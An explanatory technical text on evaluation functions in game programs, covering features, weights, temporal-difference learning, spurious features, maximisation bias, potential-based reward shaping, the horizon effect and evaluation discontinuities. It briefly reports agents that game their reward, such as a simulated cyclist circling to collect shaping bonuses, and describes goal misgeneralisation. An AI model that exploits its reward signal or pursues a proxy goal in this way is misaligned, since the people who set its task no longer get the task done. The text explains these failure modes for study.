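# Implicit subgoals and spurious features in learned value functions

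## Value functions, features and implicit subgoals

A value function estimates how well a game or task will turn out from its current state. In a board game, it usually estimates the chance of winning. It bases the estimate on features, which are measurable properties of a state, such as a lead in pieces, the number of legal moves, or control of the central squares. Some features help bring about a win, while others only tend to appear in games that end well. A program that picks moves by their estimated value will steer towards both kinds. A feature it steers towards is an implicit subgoal if nobody set that feature as a goal.

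### Why a program needs an estimate

In principle, a chess program could do without a value function. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and its rules end every game after a finite number of moves, so a program could follow every line of play to its result and work backwards to the best move. Shannon (1950) showed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that this is impossible in practice. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of forty such pairs gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Looking up the best move in a dictionary of all chess positions is also impractical, because the dictionary would need about 10⁴³ entries.

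A game program can look a few moves ahead, a distance programmers measure in plies. A ply is one move by one side, so two plies cover a move and the reply to it. The search usually stops well before the end of the game, so the program needs a value function to give each position where it stops a number that stands in for the result. In game programs, this value function is called an evaluation function.

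The program then works back from these scores to the current position, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. Shannon gives a small example in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. After Black's best reply, the three White moves score +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the same pairing of a search function and an evaluation function in Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

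According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation*, a perfect evaluation function would return only −1, 0 or 1, for a loss, a draw or a win, and a program using it would need to search just one move ahead. Such a function exists for some games. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a player can write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the side about to move always loses against correct play. Nobody knows a rule like this for chess, so chess programs rely on properties that usually go with winning.

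Even a good feature can mislead if the program measures it at the wrong moment. When White captures a queen in the middle of an exchange, White is a queen ahead for only one ply, until Black recaptures. Shannon therefore wanted machines to evaluate only quiet positions, with no exchange under way. Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program for the IBM 704 that took a similar approach. It normally looked at least three plies ahead, and went deeper when there were captures to resolve.

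### Features and weights

The simplest evaluation function is a weighted sum:

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here V is the value of the position, each f is a feature, and each w is a weight, the number by which the function multiplies that feature. Shannon's example for chess has this form. Each of its features is a difference between the two sides, and the symbol Δ stands for White's count minus Black's:

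V = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

K, Q, R, B, N and P count a side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count its doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend. M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side has. Suppose White has one more knight than Black, two fewer pawns, one more doubled pawn and eight more legal moves. The sum is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so the function rates White as a little more than a pawn ahead.

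Shannon acknowledged that the 0.5 and the 0.1 were his own rough estimates, and that the 200 for the king was an artificial way of making checkmate outweigh everything else. He wrote that the principles behind the features, which generalise from many games, have only "a kind of statistical validity". Each probably has counterexamples. Turning a player's idea into a feature also loses part of the idea. Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, observed that skilled players' concepts are subtle and complex, and that a programmer has to reduce them to their simplest form. To measure mobility, for example, the program counts all legal moves, including useless ones, whereas a strong player considers whether the pieces have somewhere useful to go.

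A feature's influence depends on both its weight and how much the feature varies from one position to another. Shannon's function gives mobility a weight of only 0.1 per move, but a difference of twenty moves is worth two pawns.

In a neural network, by contrast, nobody lists the features. A typical game network takes as input which piece stands on which square, and each layer computes new quantities from the layer before. The quantities in the middle layers serve as features, and training produces them along with the weights. They need not correspond to anything a player has a name for. This can also happen with hand-made features. Samuel found some of his checkers terms more or less by accident, and they had little to do with the usual lore of the game, but he could at least read his list. In a network, the effect of one quantity can also depend on many others, so an advanced pawn can count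 heavily in one position and hardly at all in another, and there is no single number for what it is worth.

Networks and other learned value functions commonly output a chance of winning between 0 and 1, whereas Shannon's function outputs a sum in pawns. Near 0 or 1 they can saturate, which means that nearly all available moves receive the same extreme value and the function no longer distinguishes between them. Samuel described an early form of this problem. With two kings against one, practically every position is a win, so every move leads to a winning score, including moves that waste time. He subtracted a little from the score for each ply of distance, so that a near win scored higher than a remote one.

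### Reward, value, policy and critic

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, use four terms that are easy to run together.

The reward is the signal that defines the task. In chess, it might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, given only at the end of the game. The value of a state is a prediction of the reward still to come. A strong centre earns a chess program no reward, but positions with a strong centre can have a high value if they tend to lead to wins.

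A policy is the rule or network an agent uses to pick its actions. One simple policy is to play the legal move that leads to the highest value. Many modern agents have a separate policy network, which proposes actions directly. Training then often uses a critic, a value function that evaluates the policy's actions. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely.

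The distinction matters because it gives a feature two ways to affect behaviour. In a program that searches, the value function scores positions during play, so a feature it overweights can change the next move. A critic may be used only during training, but its errors can persist in the policy, which has learned to favour actions the critic rated highly.

### Self-play and temporal-difference learning

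A learning program can generate its own training games through self-play. It plays both sides, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength and never runs out of games. Samuel's program did this in the 1950s. The best-known later case is AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. As Bratko (2018) recounts in *AlphaZero*, it started with only the rules of each game and needed less than 24 hours for each to surpass every human and every existing specialised program. However, a self-play program observes which features go with winning in games between versions of itself, and a different opponent may play differently.

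The result of a game comes late and is weak evidence about any one move. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier states, actions or features deserve credit for that result. One approach is to wait for the result and then correct every estimate the program made along the way. Temporal-difference learning instead adjusts the value of a state during the game, towards the value of the states that follow it. If the program puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent, and a few moves later at 70 per cent, the earlier estimate was probably too low, so the program raises it somewhat. The actual result is used only at the end of each game, but over many games it affects the values of earlier and earlier positions, back towards the opening.

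Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) set out the general method and noted that Samuel's checkers player had already used it. Samuel described trying to make the score of the current position look like the score at the end of the most likely chain of moves.

When the value function is a weighted sum of features, a program can raise its estimate for a position only by changing the weights. Any feature of the position may then get credit for the improvement, whether or not it contributed.

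### Where the idea of an implicit subgoal comes from

Shannon wanted his evaluation function to capture "long term" advantages, whose effects last longer than the lines of play a machine can calculate. His appendix lists control of the centre and mobility among them. He also noted that the weights affect the style of play, so a program that gives high values to positional weaknesses will play positionally.

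Samuel described features as goals. He wrote that the terms with small coefficients should measure criteria "related as intermediate goals to the criteria measured by the larger terms". Progress on the small terms indicates that the machine is heading the right way and that the large terms will eventually rise. He reasoned that if the program could look far enough ahead, it would only have to check whether it was still in the game. Since it cannot, the programmer substitutes the ratio of pieces and lets the search run until one side gains a piece. Often the search cannot get that far either, so the program tests for a positional advantage, and so on.

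Nothing in a weighted sum makes the small terms serve the large ones, as Samuel said they should. Under Shannon's weights, eleven extra legal moves are worth 1.1 and a pawn is worth 1, so a program will give up a pawn for eleven extra moves when the other terms are equal. It will do this whether or not the extra mobility leads to an attack. Mobility was included because it tends to help win the game, but the sum does not represent that reason.

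Samuel also noticed that reversing the sign on piece advantage, a large term, makes the program play give-away checkers. It loses its pieces as fast as it can, and learning only makes it better at this. He therefore fixed the sign himself and regarded it as part of the definition of the task.

Piece advantage in Samuel's program was therefore an explicit subgoal, as was every term in Shannon's formula, because a person had chosen each one and its weight. Subgoals become implicit when the program sets its own weights, as Samuel's later did for its other terms. A neural network's subgoals are more implicit still, since possibly nobody knows which features it has learned to favour. "Implicit subgoal" describes only a program's behaviour. A program can have mobility as an implicit subgoal without containing any plan to increase mobility, because it just plays the move with the highest value.

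### Weak, spurious and reliable features

A weak feature has a real but small correlation with success. Control of the centre in checkers is an example. Samuel's first scoring formula had four terms, and the one he ranked least important combined control of the centre with the advancement of pieces.

Weak features can be very useful. In most positions of a well-played game, no capture is in sight and the moves hardly differ in material. Suppose holding the centre raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent. A player who would otherwise choose at random among moves that look equal gives nothing up to gain those two percentage points, and small advantages like this may add up to a large one over a game.

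A spurious feature accompanied success in training without helping to cause it, and it may stop predicting success when conditions change. Suppose a program learns chess from the records of masters' games, in which the side that gives up its queen wins nine times in ten because masters rarely give up a queen unless they have calculated that they get something better for it. In those records, "has just given up the queen" would be one of the best predictors of victory. But the calculation leads to both the sacrifice and the win, so a program that copies the sacrifice without the calculation is left a queen down. The feature is worthless as a goal, even though it correlates with winning far more strongly than the centre feature does in checkers.

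A reliable feature predicts success across opponents, stages and environments, even when the agent acts to obtain it. A lead in pieces is nearly reliable in both chess and checkers. It helps against strong and weak opponents, early and late in the game, and a player who sets out to win a piece and succeeds is usually better off. It still has exceptions, such as a lead held midway through an exchange of queens. Other features predict success for only part of a game. Shannon noted that an exposed king is a weakness until the endgame, so a program that learned only from middlegames would keep protecting its king after it no longer needed to.

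A feature can be both weak and reliable, because "weak" describes the size of a correlation and "reliable" describes how well it holds up when conditions change and when the agent tries to exploit it. The size of the correlation in the training games therefore does not show which features are safe to pursue. In the records of masters' games, the more strongly correlated feature would be the less safe one. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent in new conditions competently pursues something that was only correlated with the intended goal in training.

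Three questions remain. How do features acquire value, including features that do nothing to help? When do features determine what an agent does, and when does a result that the search can reach override them? To what extent does learning separate reliable features from unreliable ones?

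## Why a feature that does not help can earn a high value

A learned weight reflects how well a feature predicted winning in the training games. A feature that does not help can therefore get a high weight if it tends to appear alongside something that does.

### A centre that does nothing

In a hypothetical board game, a lead in pieces, M, raises a player's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8, while control of the centre, C, has no effect of its own. In the training games, a player controls the centre in half of all positions and has a piece lead in 75 per cent of those positions, but in only 25 per cent of the others. Perhaps these players usually win a piece first and then use it to occupy the centre.

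A player who holds the centre wins with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. A player who does not hold it wins with probability 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. A learner that can measure only the centre therefore gives it a weight of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

The standard way to fit such a weight is least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the total squared gap between predictions and results. Let y be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With one feature f and a constant term, the least-squares weight is

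w = Cov(f, y) / Var(f)

The covariance, Cov(f, y), measures how much the feature and the result rise and fall together. The variance, Var(f), measures how much the feature varies. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the change in the result per unit of the feature. For the centre, this is 0.05 / 0.25, which is again 0.2. The formula does not account for why the feature and the result go together.

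With both features available, the weight of the centre becomes

w_C = [Cov(C, y) Var(M) − Cov(M, y) Cov(C, M)] / [Var(C) Var(M) − Cov(C, M)²]

The first product in the numerator reflects the centre's association with winning. Subtracting the second removes the part of that association that runs through the piece lead. In the example, the two products are 0.05 × 0.25 and 0.1 × 0.125, which are equal, so the centre gets a weight of 0 and the piece lead gets its true weight of 0.4. The denominator shrinks as the two features become harder to tell apart. If they always occurred together, the denominator would be zero, and no number of games would be enough to separate their effects.

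Most programs can measure what matters, but only imperfectly. A piece count taken midway through an exchange, for instance, can show a lead that is about to vanish. Suppose the learner's reading of the piece lead is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Least squares then gives the reading a weight of about 0.20 and the centre a weight of about 0.14, because the centre provides further evidence about the piece lead. When the reading shows a lead, the lead is real in 92 per cent of positions with the centre, but in only 57 per cent of positions without it. Multiplying that gap of 35 percentage points by the 0.4 that a real lead is worth gives the centre's weight of 0.14.

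This weight is correct as a prediction, and a million more games between the same players would only make the figure of 0.14 more precise. The problem arises when the program uses the weight to choose moves. Suppose that taking the centre uses up time, which lowers the chance of winning by 0.05, and that every learner estimates this loss correctly.

| What the learner can measure | Weight of piece lead | Weight of centre | Estimated gain from taking the centre | True gain |
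|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre only | none | 0.20 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Centre and exact piece lead | 0.40 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Centre and a piece reading that is wrong 20% of the time | 0.20 | 0.14 | +0.09 | −0.05 |

The learner with an exact piece count is the only one that does not take the centre. The other two take it but do not gain the piece lead that usually accompanied it in the training games. For them, taking the centre is an implicit subgoal, and it makes them lose more often.

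A small sample can produce the same result without any hidden cause. A feature that is present half the time and unrelated to everything else will typically get a weight of around 0.1, positive or negative, by chance after 100 games, and about 0.01 after 10,000. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, also notes that spurious variables can make a linear value function generalise poorly even when they are uncorrelated.

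### Credit passed back from later positions

Least squares, as used above, needs the final result of each game. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the weights of a linear value function after every move:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] fᵢ(s)

The positions before and after the move are s and s′. The reward r is zero until the game ends. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1, but in board games it is usually 1. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better things turned out than the earlier estimate. The step size α determines how strongly the learner reacts to this error, and fᵢ(s) is the amount of feature i in the earlier position.

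The error is the same for every feature. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after a move, α is 0.1, and the player had both a piece lead and the centre. Both weights then increase by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, whichever feature caused the improvement. An absent feature has fᵢ(s) = 0, so its weight does not change.

The learner can separate the piece lead from the centre only if the games vary. If a player sometimes has each without the other, the errors will differ and the weights will diverge. For features that are either present or absent, a weight stops drifting when the errors average zero over the positions where its feature is present. A centre weight of 0.2 can meet that condition in a learner that has no piece count, because its predictions for centre positions are right on average.

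Temporal-difference learning can also spread unearned credit because it learns from its own estimates. Suppose the learner already values occupying the centre at 0.2, and a certain pawn move often prepares the way to occupy it. Each time the pawn move leads to the centre, the estimate rises, and the pawn move gets some of the credit. If the learner is wrong about the centre, it becomes wrong about the pawn move too. The results of games correct these errors only from the end of the game backwards, and only if the features let the value function distinguish the misleading positions from the good ones.

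### Results under the current policy

Temporal-difference learning of this kind estimates how a position turns out when both sides keep playing like the players in the training games. It learns V^π, the expected result under their policy π, which can be quite different from V*, the value under best play. A position with one hard-to-find winning move and thirty losing ones has a value of 1 for a player who always finds the move, and close to 0 for a player who never does.

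Abramson and Korf took the idea to its limit in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions* (1987), where they defined the value of a position as its expected result if both sides played at random from then on. To compare this value with a standard evaluation function, they built the complete game trees of tic-tac-toe and 4-by-4 Othello and checked how often each picked a move that best play would not. The random-play value made about a sixth as many errors in tic-tac-toe and about a third as many in Othello.

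Abramson and Korf estimated a position's value on the full 8-by-8 Othello board by sampling random games. With neither side looking ahead, the sampling program won 48 games to 2 against an expert-designed function that scored the occupied squares. The sampler sometimes needed an hour for a move, while its opponent never needed more than two seconds. Still, the match shows that a value can rank moves usefully even if it is the value of a policy that no sensible player would follow. Abramson and Korf reasoned that a strong position should be easier to win than a weak one for any kind of player, including one who moves at random.

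That reasoning fails when the outcome depends on a single reply. If nine of the opponent's ten replies lose for the opponent and the tenth wins, the position is worth 0.9 against a random opponent and 0 against a good one. Abramson and Korf themselves warned against relying on expected outcomes near the end of a game, where few continuations remain and averaging over them can be badly misleading.

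In self-play, π is the program's own policy. If the program has never learned to attack an overextended centre, positions with one do well in its games, and the feature gets a high weight. That weight is accurate against the program itself, but the feature may be a liability against an opponent who knows the attack, and the training results would not show this.

### Choosing the highest estimate

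Q-learning aims to learn the value of best play directly, by estimating the value Q(s, a) of each action a in state s. Its training target for an action is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the current policy would have chosen that action. This removes the dependence on the current policy's mistakes, but the action with the highest estimated value is often one the learner has overestimated.

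Suppose thirty moves all have a true winning chance of 0.5, and each estimate of that chance has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the thirty will be about 0.60, and with ten moves it would be about 0.58. This overestimate from taking the highest value is called maximisation bias.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that errors in estimated action values can make the highest estimate too high, whatever the source of the errors. Suppose a state has m equally good actions, and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero but have a mean square C above zero. The highest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For example, with two actions, if one estimate is 0.05 too low, the other must be 0.05 too high, and the learner picks the one that is too high.

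*Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) states that, for a linear value function, the maximum action value, averaged over the random weights that training might produce, is at least as large as the maximum of the averaged action values. Q-learning uses this maximum in its training target, so the overestimate enters the weights and later targets build on it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) attributes the systematic overestimation in Q-learning to this use of the maximum. Using one value function to select an action and a separate one to evaluate it reduces the overestimation. Later sections cover remedies of this kind.

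Search involves the same kind of selection. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) points out that taking maxima over noisy estimates biases the values in a search tree upwards, and that greater depth compounds the error. In a game against an opponent, part of this bias cancels out, because the program assumes that the opponent picks the replies with the lowest scores, which will often be underestimates. But the program still chooses its own move at the top of the tree by taking the highest score.

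*Search or Scoring?* (2026) analyses planners that compare candidate actions by predicting their outcomes. It splits each predicted cost into the real cost and an error. When the errors are large, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost is usually the one whose real cost is most underestimated. A larger search then mainly lowers the predicted cost, and choosing among more candidates from the same set stops helping.

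This can happen without random noise. In an example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), the outcome of a treatment rises steadily with the dose up to a peak, then falls to zero at the full dose. The data contain no noise, but the learner can fit only a straight line through the origin. If the peak is at 80 per cent of the full dose and the outcome there is 1, the fitted line predicts 0.9 at the full dose. The learner chooses the full dose, where the line is highest, and gets an outcome of zero.

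A weighted sum has the same weakness with any feature that is good in moderation. For example, advancing pawns in the centre may help up to a point and then leave them undefended. If most training positions lie below that point, the feature gets a positive weight. A program that maximises the sum will keep advancing the pawns past that point, where the weight has the wrong sign.

### Exact at the end and constant along best play

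Christensen and Korf (1986) identified two conditions under which these problems disappear. First, the evaluation function must give the actual result when the game is over. Second, its value must stay the same after a best move from any position. A function that meets both conditions yields perfect play with a search of only one move.

To prove this, start from any position s and follow best play to the end of the game, through positions s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Since the value stays constant,

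H(s) = H(s₁) = H(s₂) = … = H(s_N)

Since the evaluation is exact at the end, H(s_N) is the result of the game. The true value V*(s) is by definition the result of best play from s. So H equals V* at every position, and the move with the best score is a best move.

The condition must hold "from every position" because a program compares all its legal moves, including blunders, so the evaluation has to be right after blunders too. If H were constant only along the games that good players play, the positions after a blunder could have any score, and the program might play the blunder. Training games between strong players contain few such positions.

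Temporal-difference learning also pushes a value function towards constancy, because it moves each estimate towards the next one. But it does so along the moves that the current policy plays, which may not be the best moves. Christensen and Korf used their constancy condition to learn weights for the chess pieces.

For a function that is exact at the end but not quite constant, the same chain of positions gives the size of the error:

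V*(s) − H(s) = [H(s₁) − H(s)] + [H(s₂) − H(s₁)] + … + [H(s_N) − H(s_{N−1})]

The middle terms cancel, leaving H(s_N) − H(s). The error at a position is therefore the net change in the evaluation from there to the end of the game, if both sides play optimally.

### Why counting pieces works in checkers and fails in Othello

Christensen and Korf used their conditions to explain why counting pieces makes a good evaluation function for checkers but a poor one for Othello, even though the player with more pieces at the end wins Othello. They argued that the count stays fairly constant under good play in checkers but swings widely in Othello.

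An ordinary move in checkers leaves the difference in piece count unchanged, and a single capture changes it by one. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and every trapped disc changes colour. The new disc adds one to the player's lead and each turned disc adds two, so every move changes the difference by at least three. Each player starts with two discs. The first move makes the count 4 to 1, and a reply that turns one disc makes it 3 to 3.

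In practice, piece count is much more useful in checkers than in Othello, even though it identifies the winner less reliably at the end of the game. In Othello, the player with more discs at the end always wins. In checkers, a player who has pieces left but cannot move them loses, and a player who is a piece ahead may only draw. The difference in usefulness must therefore come from what happens before the end.

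A feature's later changes hurt play when they differ from one option to another, so wide swings alone are not enough to do harm. If we add 10 points to a perfect evaluation function for every move played so far, its value changes at every move, but the program still plays perfectly because all the moves it compares get the same bonus. The regular rise and fall of the disc count in Othello is partly harmless for the same reason, since the same player has always just moved when a program compares positions at equal depth.

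Counting discs in Othello gives equal credit to a corner disc, which can never change colour because no line of discs can trap it, and a disc in the open, which may change colour many times. A player with a large lead can also run short of moves, because a legal move must turn over an opposing disc and the opponent has few left. A move that gains many discs in the middle of the game may therefore lose more of them later than a move that gains few.

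The problem is with the current disc count, but the final count is still a good measure of the result. Abramson and Korf used the expected difference in discs at the end of the game as another target for learning an Othello evaluation function. To finish with the most discs, a player has to stop trying to maximise the current count.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers sometimes add a feature to the reward itself so that an agent does not have to wait too long for feedback. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm, who ran the experiment, gave the agent a bonus whenever it rode towards the goal, with no matching penalty when it moved further off. The agent rode in circles with a radius of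 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a few states in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 each time, and an agent that repeats this loop forever collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

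Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent then gets a bonus when the potential rises and loses the same amount when the potential falls. In the row of states, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4. The round trip therefore earns −2, as it did without the bonus.

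The theorem is that such a bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged. To prove it, add up the bonuses along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between Φ(s₀) and Φ(s_T) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the process continues forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends only on the starting state, so adding it to every policy's total cannot change which policy is best. Klassen also shows that the value of every action in state s drops by Φ(s) under any policy, so policies that were nearly best remain nearly best.

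Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form, apart from a positive rescaling of the reward, may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cautions that this result only rules out a guarantee for every environment, and that other bonuses can be safe in environments with extra structure.

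In tasks that end, the potential of the final states can change which one the agent prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent coming from a state with a potential of 0 gets 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so for any γ above about 0.1 it prefers the state with no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever a sequence stops fixes this, because the agent then gives back everything it has gained from the potential.

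### Why a score where the search stops has no such protection

An evaluation function looks much like a potential, since both assign a number to every position. Sorg and colleagues proved that the resemblance is exact within a search of fixed depth. Suppose the search stops after H moves, and the program adds a score L(s_H) for the position it has reached. Up to a constant that depends only on the starting position, this total equals the one it would get from a potential-based bonus with Φ = L:

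rewards along the line + γᴴL(s_H) − L(s₀)

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the same expression for any fragment of a longer sequence. The term −L(s₀) is the same for every line, so it does not affect the comparison between them. The term γᴴL(s_H) differs between lines, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues holds only if this term vanishes. It shrinks to zero in an infinite process, and Grześ's rule sets it to zero at the end of a game. When a search stops in the middle of a game, the term remains in full.

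Setting it to zero there would restore the guarantee but also remove the evaluation function, which is the program's only basis for comparing unfinished lines.

In the worked example, let the potential of the centre be 0.2 and let γ be 1. An agent that could search to the end of the game would count a bonus of 0.2 for taking the centre and a loss of 0.2 when the game ended. These cancel, leaving only the disadvantage of 0.05, so the agent would not take the centre. A program that searches four plies counts the bonus but not the loss at the end, and estimates a net gain of 0.15. After its next move it searches four plies again, and giving up the centre now looks like a loss of 0.2. Its estimates leave out the loss at the end until the search reaches the end of the game.

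Discounting can reduce the effect. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, with a linear value function, the influence of approximation error shrinks exponentially as the search gets deeper. With γ at 0.9, a score twenty steps away is weighted at about 12 per cent. But in a game where a win is worth the same whenever it comes, γ is 1 and the score counts in full at any depth. Deeper search then helps only by reaching the end of the game or positions that are easier to judge.

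The score where the search stops also does not depend on the moves that led there. Sorg and colleagues show that a general reward function can distinguish two lines that end in the same position, whereas an evaluation of the final position cannot. This would not matter if the evaluation were complete and correct, because the position would contain everything relevant, but an evaluation built from a few features loses some of that information. It can give the same score to a centre that a player occupied with an extra piece and a centre that the program took by giving something up, apart from any difference due to the loss itself.

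A Q-learner that stores a separate value for every state and action can overwrite a bad starting potential, given enough experience of each state and action. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compared two such learners. One received a potential-based bonus, and the other received no bonus but had Φ(s) added to its initial values. Given the same experience, both made the same updates, so a misleading potential has the same effect on learning as misleading initial values.

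A fixed evaluation function has no such opportunity, because nothing updates it during the search. A learner with only a few shared weights can keep updating them without correcting the mistake. In the worked example, the weight of the centre settles at 0.14 when the piece reading is unreliable, so further training on the same kind of games brings it back to 0.14 from any starting value.

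## How features decide moves when the win is out of sight

A wrong weight loses games only when it changes a move. If a program's search finds one line that wins a piece and the others do not, the program normally plays that line. Minor features decide the move when the lines tie on all the larger features. Such ties are common when the result of the game lies beyond the search, and they also occur when the game seems settled and every move scores as a win.

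### Small weights and frequent ties

Take a value function with two terms:

V = 1.0M + 0.1C

M is the lead in pieces and C is the lead in central squares. The board has four central squares, so the centre term stays between −0.4 and 0.4 and can never make up for a lost piece.

Suppose the program makes 100 moves, and on 20 of them the search finds a way to win or save a piece. The piece term decides those 20. On the other 80, the best moves all lead to the same piece count, so the 0.1 term for central squares decides between them, as long as they differ in the centre. A weight of 0.01 would decide those 80 the same way. The size of a small weight matters only relative to other small weights. If the function also gave 0.02 for each legal move, a central square would be worth five extra legal moves at a weight of 0.1, but only half a legal move at 0.01.

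The centre term has far less influence on the program's predictions. Suppose M and C vary independently across positions, with standard deviations of 2 and 1.5. The piece term then has a variance of 4 and the centre term a variance of 0.0225, about 0.6 per cent of the total. A learner with the wrong sign on the centre weight would predict results almost as well as before, but it would steer away from the centre on 80 moves out of 100. A good fit to the training games is therefore weak evidence that the small weights are right. Each wrong choice may do little harm, because the centre is a weak feature, but the program makes many of them.

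Deeper search breaks some of the ties. If it finds a piece to win or save on 40 moves out of 100 instead of 20, the centre decides only the other 60. But the program also searches deeper for positions with a better centre, so it can pursue the centre over more moves.

Ties can also arise in a large exchange. Samuel valued kings and ordinary men in checkers at three to two, so two kings were worth exactly three men. Samuel noted that the program would trade one for the other, in either direction, if it gained some positional advantage, so the minor terms could determine whether five pieces left the board.

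### Losses pushed over the horizon

In 1973 Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a fault he called the horizon effect, which can occur even when the evaluation function counts pieces correctly. In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980), he summarised it as a quirk of the search that makes a program treat a hopeless problem as solved.

Suppose a chess program searches four plies and its bishop is trapped. The opponent needs one move to attack the bishop and another to capture it, so the loss comes at ply 4. A bishop is worth 3, so every quiet move scores −3. The program can also push a pawn to attack the opponent's queen. The opponent has to respond, and takes the pawn. This delays the capture of the bishop to ply 6, beyond the search. The pawn push scores −1, so the program plays it.

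On the next turn the bishop is still trapped. A quiet move now scores −4, while another pawn sacrifice scores −2, so the program gives up a second pawn. When it runs out of such moves, it loses the bishop anyway, for a total loss of 5 instead of 3.

Searching further when captures are available, as Samuel's program did, does not fully prevent this. After the sacrifice, the opponent plays a quiet attacking move, and a program that extends its search only for captures can stop before reaching it.

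### Steps in the evaluation

The shape of its evaluation function can also mislead a program. Berliner (1979), in *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains*, used the name "blemish effect" for cases where a small change in a position causes a sudden jump in its score. The program chooses moves that bring about a favourable jump as soon as possible and delay an unfavourable one for as long as possible.

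His example came from chess, where a king is usually safest near a corner in the middlegame and most useful near the centre in the endgame. A programmer might therefore define the endgame as any position with less than a certain amount of material on the board, and switch the king's bonus from the corner to the centre at that point.

By Shannon's piece values, the two sides start with a total of 78 points of material, not counting the kings. Suppose the endgame begins when the total falls below 30, and a king in the corner is worth +0.5 before the endgame and −0.5 in it. If 36 points remain, trading a rook for a rook reduces the total to 26. The trade leaves the material balance unchanged but lowers the score of the player with the cornered king by 1.0. A program playing that side will therefore accept almost any disadvantage worth less than a pawn to keep the rooks on the board.

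Berliner's 1980 paper works through a chess position that could count as either a middlegame or an endgame. If it counts as a middlegame, White's king is safe and Black's is exposed, but if it counts as an endgame, White's king is badly placed and Black's is well placed. White can allow an exchange of rooks or move the rook away. A program with a sharp boundary between middlegame and endgame moves the rook away, which makes Black's rook stronger and does not prevent the endgame.

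Avoiding exchanges is an implicit subgoal here, because the function has no term for keeping rooks on the board. The subgoal comes entirely from the boundary between phases, and the programmer may have been right about where the king belongs in each phase.

*Making Judgments*, by Berliner, gives a simpler example of a program that needs daylight and represents day and night as a variable with two values. The program may arrange its search to check the conditions just before nightfall and then rate the plan as good, although a few more steps would have shown the problem. The result resembles the horizon effect, but Berliner attributed it to the size of the jump in the variable rather than the fixed depth of the search.

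Other programs share this fault. Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation Discontinuity* describes chess programs that, near such a boundary, search for ways to switch or avoid switching phases instead of improving their position. Berliner suspected that the fault had also held back Samuel's checkers program. Samuel had reduced features with a wide range to a few values so that he could combine them, which creates steps, and the combinations did not improve the program's play.

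### Terms a program can drive to zero

Designers usually go beyond a weighted sum because the importance of one feature depends on another. Multiplying the two features captures this dependence but creates new dangers, including volatility. If each feature ranges from 0 to 50, their product ranges from 0 to 2,500, which can swamp the rest of the function.

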